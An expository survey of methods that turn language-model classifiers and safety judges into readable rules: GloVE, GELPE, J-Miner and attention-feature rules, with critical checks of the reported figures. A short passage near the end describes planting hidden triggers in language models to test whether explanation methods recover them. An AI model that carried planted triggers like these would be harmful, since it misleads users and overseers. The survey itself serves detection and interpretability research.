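Single words are a poor guide to harm, because "kill" can appear in a threat or in a question about weeds. Many companies now screen prompts with a judge, a language model that assesses text against a stated criterion. *Granite Guardian* (2025) reports that IBM's judge of the same name detects risks including violence, social bias and attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. IBM's documentation describes the judge's general criterion, harm, as "content considered generally harmful", which gives users little idea of which text it will flag.

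In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) try to express a judge's policy as rules about concepts. Their first algorithm, CLoVE, explains individual decisions. They illustrate it with the prompt "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?", which a judge wrongly labelled harmful.

1. A second language model, the generator, argues for each possible label and condenses its arguments into short concepts. For "harmful" it proposes "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery". For "harmless" it proposes "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".
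2. LIME finds the words that pushed the judge towards each label. "Cut off" favoured "harmful", while "fish" and "cooking" favoured "harmless".
3. A language model acting as verifier checks whether the words for a label support each of its concepts, and removes those they don't.
4. The remaining concepts form the explanation: harmful BECAUSE of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, DESPITE the culinary context and genuine inquiry.

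The DESPITE clause can help someone correct the judge, because it suggests an exception to add, in this case for cooking.

Gajcin and colleagues claim that CLoVE verifies that the concepts can flip the judge's decision, but the algorithm never reruns the judge with a concept added or removed. It only uses another language model to check whether each concept fits a few words. "Genuine inquiry" passed, although "fish" and "cooking" are weak evidence that a question is sincere. The generator also produces concepts supporting both labels, whatever the judge decided. If the judge had correctly output "harmless" and LIME had found the same words, CLoVE would have produced the same four concepts with the two clauses swapped. The explanation therefore lists considerations for each label without showing why the judge chose one.

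### Merging the concepts into rules

GloVE, the second algorithm, combines the explanations of many prompts into a graph with two groups of concepts, those that support "harmful" and those that support "harmless". Each explanation adds an arrow from each of its BECAUSE concepts to each of its DESPITE concepts, so the fish prompt adds four arrows.

GloVE then repeatedly shrinks the graph. It picks a cluster of similar concepts from one group, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and has a language model suggest several labels that might cover them all. A program called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each concept entails each label, that is, that the label must apply whenever the concept does. GloVE chooses the label that the most concepts entail with a probability above a threshold. It merges those concepts into that label, moves their arrows to it and leaves the other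 concepts unchanged.

Gajcin and colleagues give another example, "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?", which a judge might call harmful BECAUSE of a weapon-making request DESPITE the video game context. Suppose GloVE merged "weapon-making request" and "cutting off heads" into "violence". The resulting rule would be:

```
harmful  IF       violence
         DESPITE  culinary context, genuine inquiry,
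                  video game context
```

The rule matches a text that contains violence and at least one of the three DESPITE concepts. It therefore doesn't match "Write a threat to my neighbour", which contains violence but none of the three, even though this prompt is worse than either of the original prompts. Another rule or the default has to catch it.

Opposite rules can also match the same prompt. If the judge labelled a question about jointing a chicken harmless BECAUSE of the culinary context DESPITE the violence, GloVE would add the reverse rule, and the fish prompt would match both. Rules over words often conflict by accident, but the BECAUSE/DESPITE format makes conflicts likely, so the tie-break matters a great deal.

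Gajcin and colleagues prove that every arrow in the original explanations has a counterpart in the final graph after merging. However, merging creates combinations that no explanation contained. The example rule would label a question about fighting dragons in a video game harmful, regardless of how the judge labels such questions. They also prove a lower limit on how likely a merged concept is to apply, but each round of merging in GloVE reduces that limit. With a threshold of 0.9, five rounds multiply it by $0.9^5$, or about 0.59.

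### GloVE against GELPE

Gajcin and colleagues tested both methods on Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, a similar judge from Meta. Each cell gives GloVE's result first and GELPE's second. A negative accuracy gap means the rules were more accurate than the judge.

| Data set | Granite Guardian: fidelity (%) | Granite Guardian: accuracy gap (points) | Llama Guard: fidelity (%) | Llama Guard: accuracy gap (points) |
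|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88 / 61 | −2 / 29 | 93 / 97 | −6 / −2 |
| HarmBench | 98 / 34 | 1 / 63 | 97 / 99 | −5 / −1 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95 / 22 | 3 / 78 | 97 / 99 | 1 / −1 |
| BeaverTails | 71 / 71 | 10 / 10 | 73 / 73 | −2 / 24 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 83 / 71 | 1 / −5 | 57 / 68 | −6 / 17 |
| SafeRLHF | 84 / 56 | 3 / 34 | 70 / 61 | 5 / 33 |
| XSTest | 74 / 52 | 0 / 0 | 60 / 63 | 0 / 0 |

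For Granite Guardian, GloVE had higher fidelity on six data sets and tied on BeaverTails. For Llama Guard, GELPE had higher fidelity on five data sets, tied on one and had lower fidelity on one.

The most striking scores come from data sets with few or no harmless examples. All 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests are unsafe, according to *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), and *WildGuard* (2024) describes HarmBench as 239 harmful prompts. When every prompt is harmful, a rule set that always outputs "harmful" is 100% accurate, and its fidelity is the share of prompts that the judge flags. On both data sets, GELPE's rules for Llama Guard have 99% fidelity and are 1 point more accurate than the judge, the same scores that a constant answer of "harmful" would get if the judge flagged 99% of the prompts.

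For Granite Guardian on SimpleSafetyTests, GELPE had 22% fidelity. Its fidelity, accuracy gap and F1 together imply that the judge flagged about 99% of the prompts, so GELPE's rules apparently missed about 78% of the prompts. GELPE's fidelity was almost perfect for the other judge on the same 100 prompts, probably because its rules mostly defaulted to "harmful" for that judge and "harmless" for Granite Guardian. Always answering "harmful" for Granite Guardian would have given about 99% fidelity, higher than GloVE's 95%.

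The HarmBench figures are harder to interpret because some of them conflict. For Granite Guardian, GELPE's scores imply that the judge flagged only about 70% of the prompts. If so, GloVE's 98% fidelity is a real achievement. But the paper also reports an F1 of 1.0 against the judge's outputs, and 98% fidelity allows an F1 of at most 0.99. For Llama Guard, the paper reports rules with 97% fidelity that are 5 points more accurate than the judge, but rules that differ from the judge on 3% of prompts can be at most 3 points more accurate.

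Gajcin and colleagues also ran GloVE without the entailment check. For Granite Guardian, fidelity fell from 99% to 0% on SimpleSafetyTests and from 88% to 5% on AgentHarm. With two labels, 0% means the rules always gave the opposite label to the judge's, again apparently because they labelled everything "harmless" while the judge labelled it "harmful". On HarmBench, fidelity rose from 93% to 100%, although the paper reports a fall on every data set. The experiment therefore doesn't show much about the quality of the merged concepts, but it suggests results vary between runs, since the full version of GloVE scored 83% on OpenAI Moderation in the main test and 74% in this one.

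The last four data sets in the table are a better test because they mix harmful and harmless texts. OpenAI Moderation, for example, has 1,158 safe prompts and 522 unsafe ones. Over these four, GloVE averaged 78% fidelity for Granite Guardian, against 62.5% for GELPE. For Llama Guard, GloVE averaged 65% and GELPE 66%. Rules that disagree with the judge on a quarter to a third of texts are at most a rough guide to its decisions, although Gajcin and colleagues call them highly faithful.

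Fidelity alone understates GloVE's advantage over GELPE in at least one case. Both methods had 73% fidelity to Llama Guard on BeaverTails, but their F1 scores against the judge's outputs were 70% for GloVE and 16% for GELPE. These scores imply that GloVE's rules and the judge agreed that about 31% of the texts were harmful, compared with only about 3% for GELPE's rules. Almost all of GELPE's agreement with the judge was therefore on texts that both classed as harmless. GELPE's rules were also 24 points less accurate than the judge.

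### Why XSTest shows no loss

XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts. All four accuracy gaps on it are 0.0, as are the four from the experiment without the entailment check. But the rules disagreed with the judges on 26% to 48% of the prompts in the main test. At 60% fidelity, the gap is zero only if the judge alone is right on 20% of the prompts and the rules alone are right on another 20%, which could happen once but is very unlikely to happen eight times.

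The simplest explanation is an error in handling the correct labels. If the program compared outputs such as "harmful" with labels stored in another format, such as "1", no output would match. The judge and the rules would then both have an accuracy of zero, and every gap between them would be zero. Fidelity would look normal because it doesn't use the correct labels. Loading the wrong data could have a similar effect, since XSTest also exists as a set of prompts with responses, which *AprielGuard* (2025) describes. The tests with altered texts also suggest an error, because neither judge's accuracy on XSTest changed under any of seven kinds of editing, while accuracy on the other data sets rose and fell. Confirming this would require the original outputs, but the zero gaps are not good evidence that the rules lose no accuracy.

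GloVE's rules otherwise held up fairly well when Gajcin and colleagues paraphrased the texts or added typing errors.

### Who decides whether a concept applies?

A program can check for "subscribe" by searching the text, but deciding whether a prompt contains "distressing imagery" takes a language model. GloVE's rules can therefore run without the judge, but not without a neural network. They also share a weakness with soft matching in relation extraction, since a person can read the rule but can't see why the model applied it.

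The model that applies the concepts may also do much of the classification itself. If a rule outputs "harmful" when a prompt contains "a request for illegal activity", a capable model can apply it correctly using its own knowledge of what is illegal, so the rule itself describes very little. High fidelity would then show that two language models classify harm similarly. The OpenAI Moderation result for Llama Guard is consistent with this. The rules agreed with the judge on only 57% of texts but were 6 points more accurate than the judge, so their extra correct answers did not come from copying it closely. A simple control would be to ask the model that applies the concepts whether each prompt is harmful, without giving it any rules. If it agreed with the judge about as often as the rules do, the rules would be adding little.

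*Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, by Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, combines concepts in a readable regression instead of if-then rules. It also uses a language model to find the concepts, in this case ones that separate preferred responses from rejected ones, and the regression gives each concept a weight. Weights can show that a culinary context matters more than a mention of cutting, which GloVE's BECAUSE and DESPITE clauses cannot, but they are harder to turn into a written policy.

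Writing policies may be the more promising use for GloVE. In *Customising safety policies of gpt-oss-safeguard*, Gajcin extracts rules from a judge that follows a written policy, so that people can add conditions, definitions and examples to it. Gajcin reports that this improved accuracy on test data but doesn't say by how much. The rules only need to be a good first draft, so imperfect fidelity matters less.

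### Can people use the rules?

Gajcin et al. recruited 18 colleagues and gave one group GloVE's rules for XSTest and the other group GELPE's. Each person then predicted whether the judge would call ten prompts harmful. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the groups were equal in size, the difference is about two of the 90 answers each group gave.

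Nobody made predictions without an explanation, so the study can't show whether either set of rules helped. The rules' errors also limited participants' accuracy, so even someone who applied GloVE's rules perfectly would match Granite Guardian on about 74% of XSTest prompts and Llama Guard on about 60%. Participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful (p = 0.04), but with several ratings, one such result can easily arise by chance. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules.

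The students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study of anchors did much better on tables of data, but they could answer "I don't know" when no rule applied. Participants in the GloVE study had to classify every prompt, which is closer to what a global rule set is meant to let people do.

In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) studied which kinds of explanation people like and trust. They recruited 42 participants online to read film reviews and decide whether each was positive or negative, sometimes with an explanation as a hint. The source model was a support vector classifier, which is simpler than a neural network, and its accuracy was 86.3%.

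| Explanation | Type | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Chosen as most trustworthy (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | global word weights | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree | global rules | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | rules from single predictions | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | word weights for one prediction | 2.55 | 2 |

People preferred the two global explanations, but the rules sped up their answers more, and Anchors helped most. Cesarini and colleagues conclude that rules are more useful than word weights, but their test of usefulness is narrow. Participants were judging the reviews themselves, so a hint such as "if 'awful', choose negative" could save time by supplying the answer without teaching them anything about how the classifier works.

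The trust ratings seem to have depended on whether the words sounded right. Participants who chose the decision tree said that its words were "really related to the movie" or that it resembled a review. They could not tell how well each explanation copied the classifier. The logistic regression gave the same label as the classifier on at least 99% of reviews, which is unsurprising because both models add up one weight per word. The decision tree, their second choice, gave a different label from the classifier on 24% of reviews when both used 10,000 words.

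## Rules over words compared with rules over a language model's internal signals

GloVE's rules differ from GELPE's in form as well as in what they test for, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the vocabulary. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes only the vocabulary and keeps the rule's form fixed. One version tests for 16 words in the text, and the other for 16 signals inside the classifier, each named after a word. Averaged over six tasks, the word version matched the classifier's output 71.7% of the time and the signal version 88.8%.

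The 17-point difference suggests that small rules over words lose fidelity mainly because they test words, not because they are simple. But reading the internal signals requires running the classifier, and the names given to those signals can mislead.

### Reading words out of hidden layers

A language model computes a vector for each token at every layer. After the last layer, it multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, $U$, to get a score for every entry in its vocabulary. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies $U$ to vectors from earlier layers, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works fairly well near the end of the network but often fails earlier. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that the network hasn't yet rotated the earlier vectors into the coordinates that $U$ uses.

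The Jacobian lens corrects for this. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to a vector at one layer affects the final vectors at that token and all later ones, and averaged the effect over many unrelated texts. In the version that Gao and colleagues use, $h_{\ell,p}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and token $p$, $L$ is the last layer, and the word scores $r$ are

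$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{p'\ge p}\frac{\partial h_{L,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\Bigr],\qquad r_{\ell,p}=U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell\,h_{\ell,p})$$

A high score for a word means that vectors like this one tend to make the model more likely to output that word, now or later.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the two lenses on the unfinished sentence "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In a model with 34 layers, the logit lens gave "been", "not" and "a" at the lower layers shown, and "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens gave "spiders" at layer 21. Neither the prompt nor the answer ("eight legs") contains the word, but the model needs the idea of a spider to get from the prompt to the answer.

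Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. For example, its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

### From readouts to a rule

The source models are copies of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, each fine-tuned (trained further) on one task. The six two-class tasks are text-message spam, the sentiment of tweets, the formality of sentences, the sentiment of IMDB film reviews, the toxicity of online comments and sarcasm in headlines. J-Miner builds each rule as follows:

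1. Run the classifier on a text and read the vectors for every token of the text at each of the last ten layers.
2. Keep the three highest-scoring words at each token and layer. Discard label names and words from the prompt, such as "spam" and "positive".
3. Pool the remaining words. Each one is a variable that is "on" for this text if it came up anywhere, and "off" if it did not.
4. Discard variables that are on in fewer than 3% of the texts, rank the rest and keep the top 16.
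5. Fit a rule that predicts the classifier's output from the 16 variables.

The ranking uses the gap between the two classes. If $\pi_1(v)$ is the share of texts with output 1 in which variable $v$ is on, and $\pi_0(v)$ is the share for output 0, the gap is

$$\Delta(v)=|\pi_1(v)-\pi_0(v)|$$

Suppose "cash" is on in 80% of the messages that the classifier calls spam and 10% of the others, a gap $\Delta$ of 0.7. The rule "if 'cash' is on, output spam" agrees with the classifier on 80% of the first group and 90% of the second, an average of 85% over the two groups. This average equals $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\Delta$, and Gao and colleagues prove that no rule using only that variable can exceed it.

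Ranking variables one at a time reduces fidelity only slightly, at least for pairs, even though it could fill the list with near-duplicates such as "bad" and "worse". The two top-ranked variables gave 81.1% fidelity on average, compared with 82.1% for pairs chosen by trying every combination.

J-Miner fits two kinds of rule. The Boolean rule joins up to five conditions with AND and OR, and each condition requires a variable to be on or off. The scorecard gives every variable a weight $w_j$ and adds up the weights of those that are on:

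$$z=b+\sum_{j=1}^{16}w_j c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if variable $j$ is on and 0 if it is off, and $b$ is a starting score. The output is 1 if $z$ is above zero. The scorecard is strictly a linear model rather than a set of if-then rules, but it is short enough to read.

The classifier labelled the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad" negative. The lens found "amazing" at the token position of "soooo", presumably because people often stretch "so" in enthusiastic messages. "Bad" and "worse" were on too, although "worse" isn't in the tweet either. In the scorecard, the negative weights of "bad" and "worse" outweigh the positive weight of "amazing", and the total is −2.255. The Boolean rule also outputs "negative", because it outputs "positive" only if "bad" and "worse" are both off.

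"Off" means only that the word never reached the top three. It doesn't mean that the classifier represented the opposite idea.

### Sixteen words against sixteen signals

For the comparison, Gao and colleagues used the same filter and ranking to choose 16 literal words, and fitted the same kind of scorecard. The table gives results on new texts. The accuracy gap is for the signal scorecard.

| Task | Fidelity, 16 words | Fidelity, 16 signals | Fidelity, Boolean rule over signals | Classifier accuracy | Scorecard accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) |
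|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 92.3% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% | −0.3 |
| Tweet sentiment | 62.3% | 84.3% | 81.8% | 90.5% | 80.8% | 9.7 |
| Formality | 78.7% | 95.3% | 94.0% | 94.8% | 92.5% | 2.3 |
| Film reviews | 69.8% | 89.5% | 83.3% | 94.5% | 88.0% | 6.5 |
| Toxicity | 61.0% | 90.5% | 89.5% | 85.5% | 84.3% | 1.2 |
| Sarcasm | 66.3% | 75.0% | 69.3% | 88.8% | 73.8% | 15.0 |
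| Average | 71.7% | 88.8% | 86.0% | 92.0% | 86.3% | 5.7 |

Always predicting the most common class would score only 50.0% to 57.2%, so class imbalance doesn't explain these scores. A single signal matched 76.7% of the outputs on average, and five conditions came within 3 points of the full scorecard. Fidelity of 86% is very good for a rule that fits on one line.

Results vary widely by task. Spam has telltale words, so even the word scorecard did well. Sarcasm was the hardest to copy. A short list of named signals didn't capture everything the classifier uses to detect it, and increasing the number of signals from 16 to 64 raised fidelity only from 75.0% to 82.8%.

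The comparison is a fair test of small word rules but probably not of word rules in general, because it used only 16 words and most tweets contain hardly any of them. With 32 words, fidelity rose to 74.6% on the five tasks that had enough common words, still below the 80.4% that a single internal signal reached on those tasks. But GELPE's most faithful list for YouTube spam had over 500 conditions, and Gao and colleagues didn't test word rules close to that size. They also chose words by how well the words separated the classifier's outputs, not by how strongly an explainer had marked them.

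Signals also had a much smaller advantage on three tasks with more than two classes. On HateXplain, a data set of hate speech, fidelity was 66.0% with signals and 65.3% with words. On two sets of voice commands, signals were ahead by 1.3 and 4.6 points.

The advantage on two-class tasks also held for other models. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on four of the tasks with larger Qwen models and with models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. Rules over internal signals beat rules over words in all 24 combinations of task and model, by 11.5 to 35.5 points. Even the largest of these models is very small by 2026 standards.

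### Which mistakes the rules copy

With two classes, a rule set's accuracy follows from three numbers: its fidelity, the model's accuracy, and its fidelity on the model's mistakes. The classifiers were about 92% accurate, and the signal scorecards copied 66.2% of their mistakes. Using the average fidelity of 88.8%, this gives

$$A_R\approx\underbrace{(0.888-0.08\times0.662)}_{\text{right answers copied}}+\underbrace{0.08\times(1-0.662)}_{\text{mistakes corrected}}\approx0.862$$

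The reported average is 86.3%. The small difference arises because the 66.2% pools every mistake, while the other figures weight each task equally. Counting texts removes the difference. The reported percentages imply that the scorecards agreed with the classifiers on 2,903 of 3,300 texts, including 186 of the classifiers' 281 mistakes. The scorecards therefore got 2,812 texts right, including 95 that the classifiers got wrong, and the reported accuracies give the same total. It is reassuring that these figures pass, because the published figures for GLocalX and GloVE fail similar checks.

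The scorecards copied 90% of the classifiers' right answers but only 66% of their mistakes, and an auditor would want the figure for mistakes to be higher. The word scorecards copied 50.9% of the mistakes, about the same as tossing a coin.

Gao and colleagues then refitted the weights to the correct labels, keeping the same 16 signals. Fidelity stayed at 88.7%, and the refitted scorecards still copied 63.7% of the model's mistakes. This suggests that the scorecards copy mistakes mainly because the signals themselves point to the wrong label on those texts, rather than because the scorecards were trained to copy the model.

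### Signals with no matching word

On average, a signal's name appeared in the text only 9.8% of the time that the signal was on, and for toxicity only 1.5%. In one toxic comment, the lens detected "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless". When Gao and colleagues refitted the scorecards using only the cases where the name was absent, fidelity hardly changed (88.6%). It fell to 63.3% when they used only the cases where the name was present.

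This helps to explain why rules built from marked words miss so many texts. An explainer might correctly mark "dark" and "shameless" in that comment, but a rule can store only those two words. Another toxic comment may activate the same signal with different words, and the rule won't match it. A rule builder needs a separate condition for each wording, and most wordings are too rare to pass a frequency threshold. Marked words can therefore faithfully explain one prediction and still make a poor general rule. Similarly, in relation extraction, a rule kept the marked word but lost the vector that went with it.

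Despite the 9.8% figure, the classifier still uses the words in the text, because the signals are computed from them. The "hate" signal, for example, came from "dark" and "shameless". The count also treats near-synonyms as mismatches, so a "worse" signal that activates on the word "worst" would count as having no matching word. A baseline that grouped related words would show how much of the advantage comes from synonyms and how much from context.

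The names are also less trustworthy than they seem. On four tasks, Gao and colleagues replaced the Jacobian lens with two other ways of reading the same layers, the logit lens and a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary.

| Way of reading the layers | Average fidelity | Complete English words among the 64 selected names |
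|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 89.9% | 63 |
| Logit lens | 90.8% | 24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 91.7% | none (features have numbers) |

The least readable variables gave the highest fidelity. The logit lens gave many signals names in Arabic, Chinese or other scripts, or fragments such as "pekt", yet its scorecards were as good as those with sensible names. High fidelity is therefore evidence that a signal predicts the output, but not that its name describes it correctly.

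### Evidence or early verdict?

UNRAVEL's gradient-based conditions could reveal the output they were supposed to predict, and J-Miner's signals may have a similar problem. Because the prompt states the task before the text begins, the classifier has processed everything it needs to label a tweet by the tweet's last word. If the signal "bad" is active there, it might represent the classifier's label rather than something in the tweet. Removing label words such as "negative" doesn't rule this out, because "bad" means nearly the same thing.

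Gao and colleagues offer some evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that the signals merely encode the classifier's final answer. For tweet sentiment, film reviews and toxicity, signals from layer 14 alone gave 83.0% to 89.0% fidelity. Reading the label directly at that layer, from the position where the classifier gives its answer, matched the final output only 54.7% to 60.3% of the time. The scorecards also matched the classifier less often when it was wrong, whereas signals that merely encoded its answer would match wrong answers about as well as right ones.

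However, the verdict could form earlier in the text than the answer position. When Gao and colleagues ignored signals from the text's last token, without refitting the scorecard, fidelity fell from 90.5% to 85.5% on toxicity and from 84.3% to 82.3% on tweet sentiment. That is a noticeable drop for one token, but most of the information was evidently elsewhere. Applying the same lens to the model before fine-tuning would help, because if "bad" still came on at the same words, it would more likely reflect the text than the verdict.

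### Deleting the words behind a signal

Gao and colleagues also ran a more direct check by editing the texts. In each text, they deleted the words where the lens had detected the signal that contributed most to the score. They predicted that the classifier's own score would fall if that signal had raised the score, and rise if it had lowered the score. As a control, they deleted the same number of words at random.

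In the toxic comment, deleting "dark" and "shameless" turned off "hate" and three other signals. The classifier's score fell from +7.00 to −6.13, which reversed its output, and the scorecard's fell from +4.24 to −1.31. Deleting "won" and "best" instead changed neither output.

Over the six tasks, the classifier's score moved in the predicted direction 60.9% of the time after targeted deletions and 48.5% after random ones. The difference was statistically significant on every task, so the signals help identify words that affect the score. But on film reviews, the prediction was right only 51.5% of the time, against 39.0% for random deletions. The test also left out texts in which the method couldn't make a valid edit, including almost two thirds of the toxicity comments.

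Deleting words can change many signals at once, as it did here, so the test can't show that any one of them caused the output. Showing that would require changing the signal inside the network. *J-Space* reports such an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which replacing the internal signal for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6.

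### Finding the smallest set of variables

The ideal is to find the smallest set of variables that copies the classifier to a given standard. Gao and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard. No algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof shows that a fast method would also solve set cover, a problem already known to be NP-hard. In set cover, one has a list of items and several groups of them, and must choose the fewest groups that include every item. To turn this into a question about rules:

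1. Create one text for each item, and let the classifier output 1 for all of them.
2. Add one more text, for which the classifier outputs 0 and every variable is off.
3. Create one variable for each group, and turn it on in the texts whose items belong to that group.

If the chosen groups cover every item, the rule "output 1 if any chosen variable is on" is perfect. If they miss an item, all the chosen variables are off in that item's text, just as they are in the extra text. Any rule over these variables then gives both texts the same output, so it gets one of them wrong, because their true outputs differ. The smallest set of variables that allows a perfect rule is therefore the smallest cover.

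This proof doesn't depend on where the variables come from, so it also applies to rules over words. It is a good reason for the field's shortcuts, such as adding one anchor at a time or ranking words separately.

The result concerns worst cases, and very small rules are still easy to search for. The tasks had between 521 and 6,550 candidate signals, which makes at most about 21 million pairs, and a computer can try them all. But even 521 candidates allow about $10^{30}$ sets of 16. Gao and colleagues combined the search with bounds on the variables it left out, and found the exact minimum number of signals needed for 90% fidelity on the data used to build the rules: one for spam, two for toxicity and three for formality.

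### Running the rule without the classifier

Gao and colleagues trained a network to predict the 16 signals from the text, so that the scorecard could run without the classifier. The network has 33 million parameters, compared with the classifier's 800 million. They kept the scorecard unchanged.

They trained two versions of this reader. One learned only to reproduce the signals. The other also learned to predict the classifier's outputs, using an extra component that they removed after training, so every final answer still came from the scorecard.

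| Source of the 16 signals | Fidelity to the classifier | F1 for recovering the signals | Same output as the scorecard on the real signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 88.8% | – | – |
| Reader trained on signals | 91.1% | 0.686 | 88.2% |
| Reader trained on signals and outputs | 93.3% | 0.655 | 87.9% |
| Same small network, no signals or scorecard | 92.8% | – | – |

The scorecard matched the classifier better with predicted signals than with the real ones. Training on the outputs improved the match further, although it made the predicted signals less accurate. All 16 predictions were right for only 17.1% of texts, and an average of about four per text were wrong.

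The errors helped because they usually moved the score towards the classifier's output. In the version trained on outputs, 91.0% of the score changes did so. Replacing the real signals corrected the scorecard on 8.3% of texts and broke a correct match on 3.9%, a net gain of 4.4 points. On "soooo bad", even the reader trained only on signals turned off "amazing" and turned on seven more negative signals, which took the score from −2.255 to −8.782. The output was right, but the listed reasons no longer described what had happened inside the classifier.

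Sarcasm is the extreme case, with fidelity rising from 75.0% to 89.3% while the F1 for recovering the signals was just 0.363. The reader seems to have learned to classify the headlines itself and set the signals to match. The same small network had 90.2% fidelity without any signals or scorecard, so the scorecard was hardly needed. The 89.3% therefore does not show that the scorecard explains the classifier.

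The standalone version is a more attractive replacement for the classifier. Its fidelity averages 93.3%, so it is at most 6.7 points less accurate than the classifier on average. It is also about as faithful as the small network on its own, so routing every answer through the scorecard does not measurably reduce fidelity. But like GloVE's rules, it still needs a neural network to decide which conditions hold.

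### Rules for single attention features

J-Miner's rules don't describe how the words in a text turn a signal on. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied that step in the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head gives that token and all earlier ones weights that add up to 1, then outputs a weighted average of information from them.

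They trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output to break it into features, then looked for rules that predict when a feature is active. They calculated two scores from the head's learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$:

$$\text{attention}(q,k)=d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K d_k,\qquad \text{value}(k)=d_k^\top W_V^\top u$$

The vectors $d_q$ and $d_k$ are the directions of two input features, and $u$ is the direction used to detect the output feature. The attention score measures how strongly a token with feature $q$ attends to an earlier token with feature $k$. The value score measures how much information from $k$ raises or lowers the output feature. Different combinations of these scores give three kinds of rule.

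A skip-gram rule applies when both scores are positive. For example, one feature becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier. The 24,576 input features form about 600 million possible pairs, so Friedman and colleagues took the 100 earlier-token features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 current-token features with the highest attention scores. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by multiplying the two scores or by a gradient that estimates how much each pair matters on sample texts. They then joined the best pairs with OR to form the final description.

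An absence rule involves a distractor, an earlier token that draws more attention than the one in the skip-gram rule but has a negative value score. For example, one feature is usually active at "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, but not if "twitter" comes between them. The value score of "twitter" is only −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://". Because attention weights have a fixed total, "twitter" evidently acts mainly by taking attention away from "://".

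To test such rules, the researchers added a distracting word to the start of real texts, one to four times. Each extra copy lowered the feature's activity further, which is good causal evidence that the word suppresses the feature. It is less clear how common these rules are, because the paper variously gives the share of features with a distractor as over a quarter, over a third and a majority. In natural text, between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor.

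Anyone who builds rules from marked words can miss absence rules, which require that a word not appear. The texts that activate the web-address feature most strongly don't contain "twitter", so marking words in them would not reveal that "twitter" is an exception. The same problem arises in Craven's small network, where the correct rule was "1 and 2 and not 5". Reading the weights can reveal such an exception directly.

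Counting rules depend on how often a word occurs. Friedman and colleagues isolated a few, including one for a feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. Another kind could arise when skip-gram and absence rules compete, so that a feature is active only if one group of words outnumbers another. A condition that tests only whether a word is present cannot express either kind of rule.

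The researchers sampled 100 features from each head to test how well skip-gram rules predict their activity. They report that about 100 pairs describe most features well. F1 rose as they added pairs and was generally lower in later layers. They acknowledge that the test was lenient. Half the examples were those that activated the feature most strongly, and the other half were random texts in which it was inactive, so the test had few near misses that could reveal an overly broad rule. With this even split, a rule that always predicts "active" has an F1 of 0.67.

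These rules describe small parts of a model, so there is no accuracy gap to measure. A complete set would also be very large. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and each autoencoder has 2,048 features. At 100 pairs per feature, the set would contain about 29 million pairs, for a model with roughly 124 million parameters, before counting the layers between the attention heads. The conditions are simple only in the first layer, where they correspond directly to tokens. In later layers they refer to other features, which need their own descriptions.

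*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaces the fixed rule types with short Python programs, written by language models, that predict which tokens an attention head will attend to. A program can count, compare positions or check for exceptions, but the current programs still describe some heads poorly.

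## Planted behaviours: do extracted rules recover a known truth?

Rules can match a model's outputs almost perfectly and still give the wrong conditions for them. This is hard to check on an ordinary model because nobody knows the true conditions. One solution is to plant a behaviour with a known condition and test whether a method finds that condition. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Bias in LLMs?*, planted 14 triggers in each of five language models. The best method, RuleSHAP, ranked the exact condition first in 40 of the 70 cases. However, Sovrano defined the conditions using the same scores that RuleSHAP analyses, so the method would probably do worse on behaviour that a model learned in training.

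### Several rules, nearly the same outputs

Take the earlier example of a model that responds to "unacceptable" but not to "refund", although customers usually write both. In an invented sample of 1,000 messages, the words occur as follows:

| Words in the message | Messages | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| both | 300 | complaint |
| neither | 690 | other |
| only "refund" | 6 | other |
| only "unacceptable" | 4 | complaint |

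The rule "if 'refund' is present, output 'complaint'" has 99.0% fidelity. A rule that requires both words has 99.6%, and one that accepts either word has 99.4%. These rules differ from the right one on only ten messages, and a smaller sample might contain none of those messages.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still misidentify the features a model uses. In their proof, two features always have the same value, so a model that uses one and an explanation that uses the other always give the same output.

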